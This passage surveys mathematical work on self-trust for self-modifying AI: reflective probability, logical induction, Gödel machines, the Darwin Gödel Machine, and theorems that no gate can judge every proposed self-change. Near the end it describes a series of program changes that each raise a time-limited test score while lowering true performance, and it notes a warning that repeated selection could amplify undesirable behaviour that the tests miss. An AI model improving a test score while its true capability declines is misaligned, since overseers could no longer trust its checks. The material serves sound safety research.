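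Losing Löb's theorem also leaves some questions open. The theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, is provable. But reflection alone does not settle the probability of a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above a". Maurmann could only narrow that probability down to 0, a or 1.

### Criticisms of the reflection principle

The reflection principle is a fact about the probability assignment Pr, stated outside its own language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that Pr cannot assign positive probability to the same principle stated in its own language. A positive probability would have let an agent adopt the principle as a further assumption.

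Another liar sentence shows why. Let E be the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for every φ, a and b. Suppose Pr(E) = ε > 0. Choose a fraction p between 1 − ε and 1, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < p".

1. By the argument given for 0.3, Pr(G) is p.
2. The same argument also works inside the language with E as a premise. So E implies that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly p, and hence that G is false.
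3. ¬G therefore has probability at least ε. So Pr(G) is at most 1 − ε, which is less than p, and this contradicts line 1.

The principle can also allow an agent to make bad decisions. A comment on Yudkowsky's announcement describes an agent choosing between two options. Option A pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing otherwise, while option B pays $5. G is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1", so it has probability 0.1, and A appears to be worth $9. But suppose the agent evaluates each option using probabilities conditional on choosing it. If it is certain to choose B, the reflection principle need not hold conditional on choosing A. G could then have a probability above one half given A, which would make A worth less than $5. The agent would choose B, as the assignment predicted.

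The procrastination paradox also returns. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* uses reflective oracles, which were developed from Christiano's logic. They answer questions about random programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless series must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may press or wait.

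Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were below 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press. That would make the first probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 to a press at every stage, and this allows every agent to wait.

One proposed remedy is to make sufficiently late actions matter very little, much as Fallenstein and Soares did by discounting later events. One commenter doubted that a failure with infinitely many agents should count heavily against a theory, since many methods of reasoning fail in such cases. This is a fair reason not to treat the paradox as a prediction about real machines. But the agents were supposed to trust their successors because those successors would act well, and in the paradox that trust is misplaced.

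### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) dropped the requirement that probabilities be coherent at every moment. Their reasoner starts with poor probabilities and revises them as it calculates, so a program can compute them.

The program treats its current probabilities as prices at which it buys and sells shares. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.5, a share in φ costs 50 cents on day n. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of T.

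A trader is a rule for what to buy and sell each day, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. It is efficient if a program can produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means compatible with what the theorem prover has established so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

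Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Roughly, their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader and looks for prices at which this trader has no reason to trade. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist, but it applies only to continuous functions, which is why orders must be continuous.

Many properties follow from the fact that no trader can exploit the market. For example, suppose an efficient program lists a theorem φₙ for each day n. The price of φₙ on day n then approaches $1 as n grows, even if the theorem prover takes far longer than n days to reach φₙ. If the price stayed well below $1 on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying these shares and waiting for the proofs.

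The same kind of argument applies to liar sentences. For a fraction p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < p". No extra symbol is necessary here, because a program computes the prices and T can describe that program. The theorem on paradox resistance states:

Pₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows.

With p = 0.5, a share in χₙ pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. At a price of 40 cents, a buyer would gain 60 cents, and at 60 cents, a seller would gain 60 cents. If such prices kept recurring, a trader could exploit them forever, so the price must converge to 50 cents. On some days it will still be slightly below 50 cents, which makes χₙ true. But a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, and no efficient method can reliably predict which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

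### Trust that the axioms stay consistent

Let Con(T, k) be the sentence "no proof in T of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if T is consistent, then for every computable function f:

Pₙ(Con(T, f(n))) approaches 1 as n grows.

The function f can grow extremely fast. PA has fairly short proofs that it contains no proof of a contradiction in k or fewer symbols, but when k is f(n), even these would be far too long to write out. The price is close to $1 by day n without any such proof, because each of these sentences is a theorem and an efficient program can list them.

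The result also holds for stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor based on PA eventually assigns high probability to the claim that ZFC has no short proof of a contradiction, for any computable definition of "short".

A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would also satisfy these theorems, but it would accept many inconsistent theories for a very long time. A logical inductor does better when an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, one for each day. The probability it assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, however long the theories' shortest contradictions are.

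### Self-trust with limited precision

The self-trust theorem compares the price of φₙ on day n with its price on a later day m, which a program can compute from n. It avoids the problem with exact conditions by using a weight that changes gradually. Let w be 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, for some small positive δ. In between, w rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and let Eₙ be the average expected on day n. Then:

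Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w), with an error that approaches 0 as n grows.

If w could only be 0 or 1, dividing both sides by Eₙ(w) would give the original condition, Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p. Because w is gradual, today's prices can depend on information about the later price only to limited precision.

Let φₙ be equivalent to "Pₘ(φₙ) < 0.5". Suppose, for illustration, that on day n the later price, Pₘ(φₙ), seems equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001.

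| Later price | Chance | φₙ | Exact weight for "above 0.5" | Gradual weight for "above 0.5", δ = 0.01 | Gradual weight for "above 0.49", δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4999 | 0.5 | True | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5001 | 0.5 | False | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

With the exact weight, the left side of the inequality is 0, because φₙ is false whenever the weight is positive. The right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality fails by 0.25. It would fail by just as much if the later prices were closer to 0.5.

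With the gradual weight for "above 0.5", the left side is still 0 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, so the inequality fails by only that amount. This error shrinks to 0 as the later price approaches 0.5. With the weight for "above 0.49", the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.49, so the inequality holds.

A logical inductor can give φₙ a probability near 0 if it assumes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, and about 0.5 if it assumes that its later probability will be very close to 0.5. This difference hardly matters for ordinary sentences. If the inductor assumes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 95%, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95% under that assumption, even if the sentence seems unlikely today.

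### What the theorems leave out

Con(T) is the claim that no proof in T, of any length, ends in a contradiction. If T is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(T). Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the probability a logical inductor assigns to any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The price of Con(T) cannot fall to 0, because a trader could exploit the market if it did. Suppose the trader starts with $1, spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, spends 25 cents on another when the price drops below 25 cents, and so on. As the price approached 0, the trader would collect ever more shares, each of which might still be worth $1, but could never lose more than $1 in total. The same strategy applied to ¬Con(T) keeps the price of Con(T) from reaching $1.

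The probability of "no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols" therefore approaches 1 for every computable f, while the probability of "no contradiction at all" does not. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit can become certain of every Π1 sentence after confirming enough of its instances.

One can instead assume Con(T). Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices of a logical inductor for T, conditioned on Con(T), form a logical inductor for T + Con(T). If T is sound, T + Con(T) does not prove its own consistency either, so the limiting probability of Con(T + Con(T)) is again strictly between 0 and 1.

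The theorems also guarantee almost nothing about any particular day. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many days. The known bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to decide today whether to run a particular successor.

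Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, even about which sentences to investigate. The self-trust theorem is about the probabilities the same algorithm assigns later, so it doesn't show whether an agent should trust a successor with a different design.

### Trust between different reasoners

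Logical induction remains a standard reference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The survey contrasts this with programs such as FairBot, which only check whether they can find a proof within their limit.

*What comes with cheap math?* describes an unfinished project from 2026 on trust between different logical inductors. One inductor represents people as they learn, and another represents an AI system as it improves. The aim is to find out when people would be justified in trusting the AI. The approach is to adapt an existing criterion for when to defer to someone else's judgement, and then look for designs that meet it.

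Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the mathematical work and checked it in Lean. Several times, the theorem that Lean had verified differed greatly from the one described in words, and there are probably more such gaps, according to the post. The post also lists limits of its mathematical model, which leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. That omission matters for self-trust, because an agent's confidence in its successor can affect what the successor does.

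## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof or a test

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not make decisions. A program that rewrites its own code also needs a rule for when to accept a change. The Gödel machine accepts a change only after finding a proof that the new code is better, while the Darwin Gödel Machine runs the new code on sample problems.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts that run side by side. One part acts in the outside world and collects rewards, and it can be any existing learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs about the whole program, including the search itself. The proofs start from six groups of axioms, which describe:

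- how the hardware changes the computer's memory from one step to the next;
- which inputs count as rewards, and what computations and outputs cost;
- how the environment may respond to the program's outputs;
- the ordinary laws of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation;
- the program's own initial code;
- the utility function, usually the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

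The program can contain a description of its own code without circularity, because a program can include instructions for printing itself. It can also read part of its memory and record the contents as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find its output.

The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a target theorem of this form:

The expected utility of making this rewrite at time t is higher than the expected utility of not making it at time t.

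If the machine does not make the rewrite, it keeps searching and may find a better one later, so the theorem compares the rewrite with everything the current program might still do. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is always better than waiting for another. But a consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does, so in general his conclusion requires the axioms to be sound, at least for comparisons of this kind.

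The initial search divides its time among all proof-generating programs according to each one's fixed probability. If a program with probability P would find a proof in f steps, the whole search needs at most about f/P steps. For a program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that could be 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as running the program alone. The machine may later speed up its search, but it has to find the first proof with the original version.

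### Where Löb's theorem applies

Schmidhuber was often asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the first target theorem already covers them, because it concerns the machine's whole future. But this makes the theorem hard to prove when the new program will also rewrite itself.

Some rewrites avoid the problem. Suppose the machine would earn the most by pressing a lever forever. It can prove that no other behaviour earns more, then replace itself with a short loop that presses the lever. The loop contains no proof searcher, so the machine doesn't have to trust any future proofs.

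Now suppose the rewrite keeps the proof searcher and doubles its speed. Schmidhuber suggests that such a change may be easy to justify. However, the main benefit of a faster search is that the machine makes later rewrites sooner, and this is a benefit only if those rewrites are good. Let T be the machine's axioms. Unless it can show the benefit in some other way, the machine needs this principle for rewrites it has not yet found:

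If T proves that a rewrite is better, then it is better.

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that this rewrite is better, then it is better" only for rewrites that T already proves to be better. This limit is the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent, which compares each suggestion with a default, is essentially a Gödel machine if the default is to keep using the same procedure. They expect such a machine to have great difficulty proving any target theorem.

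The machine may also rewrite its axioms. Schmidhuber's example is adding theorems that follow from the original axioms, which can shorten proofs but makes nothing new provable. Adding Con(T) would make T stronger. To justify the addition by showing that the new theory is reliable, T would have to prove at least that T + Con(T) is consistent. T would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

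### Replacing the proof with a benchmark

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible to meet in practice. For example, giving a coding program more tools might improve or worsen its performance, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result.

It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that tells the model how to use its tools. The agents can rewrite this code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

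1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

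After 80 rounds, the best agents had better editing tools. They also attempted a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested them on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and with language models not used in the search.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
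| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The agents improved less when the first agent made all the changes or when the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive. The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine would have had to prove that such a change was worthwhile before making it.

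### What a good score leaves open

The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. Choosing the best of many agents favours those that happen to do well on the tasks used to compare them.

The design also assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at improving itself. Results were weaker when the modifying agent was kept fixed, which supports this assumption, but only over 80 rounds and for changes to tools and workflow. The benchmarks do not measure safety, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could amplify undesirable behaviour that the tests miss. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits.

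The agents could not change the archive, the selection rule or the tests. So no agent had to decide whether to trust its successor, and Löb's theorem was not relevant. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by judging each agent by all its descendants.

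### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Tests and proof checkers are both gates, programs that accept or reject each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Brian Moser and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and reject every other change.

They use a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate, there is a program q that does the following:

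1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p. If it rejects q, q scores 1 and would have been an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, guarantees that q can refer to its own code.

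A search program also can't meet the weaker requirement of returning one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Let the first proposal be a program that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise, and let all the other proposals be copies of p. If the search selects the first proposal, that program outputs 0 and is no better than p; otherwise, it outputs 1 and is the only improvement, which the search has missed.

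Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and has at most a one in three chance of error on any proposal. Another program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and accept a proposal when the gate's probability of accepting it is at least one half. That program would be a deterministic gate that never errs, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop someone from constructing q, but q still exists.

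A gate can easily meet one half of the requirement, either by rejecting every change, so that it never accepts a bad one, or by accepting every change, so that it never misses a good one. A Gödel machine with sound axioms is a more useful gate that never accepts a bad change, but Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that q is better than p includes proving that p scores 0, which may require proving that p runs forever. No computable set of sound axioms proves every true statement of this kind.

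### A rising test score and a falling true score

The theorems do not apply if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite. A gate can then run every proposal up to the limit and compare the results. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the limit allows.

This guarantee covers only the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise this score but lower the true score, which has no time limit. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but none within the limit. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others.

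| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that judges the time-limited score perfectly accepts all these changes. None of the programs refers to the gate or contains code to deceive it. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how quickly the two scores could diverge if the proposals adapted to the testing schedule.

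The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, performance also improved on a benchmark that was not used for selection. This is evidence against such a decline in coding ability, but not about qualities that neither benchmark measured.

### Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a result that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide in every case which ones have it.

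This limit applies only to a gate that must judge every possible program correctly. A designer can avoid it by allowing only programs that are easy to analyse, or by rejecting any change that lacks a proof. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a real machine handles only finitely many events in its lifetime.

Löb's theorem still applies after these precautions, because it limits what an agent can prove about its own proofs, whether or not a strange program like q is involved. It can prevent an agent from approving an exact copy of itself, even if the agent's gate would never in fact accept a bad change.

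The two limits also need different remedies. Requiring proofs deals with Rice's theorem, although the agent then misses some improvements. The same requirement exposes the agent to Löb's theorem. Parametric polymorphism addresses Löb's theorem by weakening what the agent proves about its successor, but it would not help a gate classify every program.

### Whether a program needs to understand itself

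In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a different requirement for sustained self-improvement. They argue that a system must be able to introspect, meaning to simulate its own operations and use the results to choose changes. They compare this with John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones.

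They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that obtains its own code and runs it inside a simulated computer. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, and that their design is equivalent to the Gödel machine in a sense that preserves the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee. They think current language models have only "quasi-introspection", partly because the models have incomplete access to their own workings. They present this as a judgement about how the models are built, not as a consequence of the theorem.

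Giving a system better access to its own code would not remove the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine has a complete description of its initial code among its axioms and still cannot prove that all its future proofs will be true. Some kinds of improvement do not require full introspection, since the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by relying on external tests. The three researchers accept that such systems can improve, but consider their dependence on human-designed benchmarks a limitation.

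### Whether the Löbian obstacle matters in practice

How seriously to take the obstacle depends on how many changes a system will make and how bad a mistake would be. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein considers an AI system that must keep its goals through billions of rewrites. She says that a less than one in 100 billion chance of error per rewrite would be enough to give the system a 99% chance of success.

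Ordinary testing cannot establish such a low risk. Even 300 billion independent tests without a failure would barely support it at the usual 95% confidence level. Fallenstein adds that the important question is how the system will behave once it is far more capable, which nobody can simulate in advance. The only way she knows to be confident enough about such abstract conclusions is to have a computer check formal proofs of them.

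The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt suggested instead using martingales, a statistical tool that can limit the total chance of failure over a very long period by making failures tend to occur together. Fallenstein replied that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but that most steps would still require extreme confidence.

One can also object that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. Fallenstein answers that people have never redesigned their own brains, and that the changes they do make are tiny compared with those an AI system might make. This weakens the comparison with people but does not show that formal proof is the only alternative.

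A more practical objection is that a system could make only changes whose effects it can check directly. Engineers already prove useful facts about many programs this way, without claiming that their proofs are reliable in general. But if a successor will design further successors using methods its parent doesn't understand, the parent needs a general reason to trust the successor's judgement, and Löb's theorem applies.

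A fixed outer program avoids this. It could search for proofs and replace only the inner part, which acts in the world. It could make that part much faster without ever having to approve a new version of itself. Its designers would have to trust only one checker, so the risk of a faulty checker would not grow with each rewrite. However, the outer program could not improve, and the inner part might interfere with the computer it runs on. If the inner part also acted on its own proofs, the outer program would again need a reason to trust them.

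Fallenstein expected a realistic system to use probabilities for most purposes and reserve proofs for claims about its own code. Even for its image-processing code, she expected proofs only of limited facts, such as the maximum running time. The obstacle therefore matters most for a system that can change every part of itself, including its checker, and where a single bad change would be disastrous. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not such a system, so its progress is no evidence that one could do without proofs.
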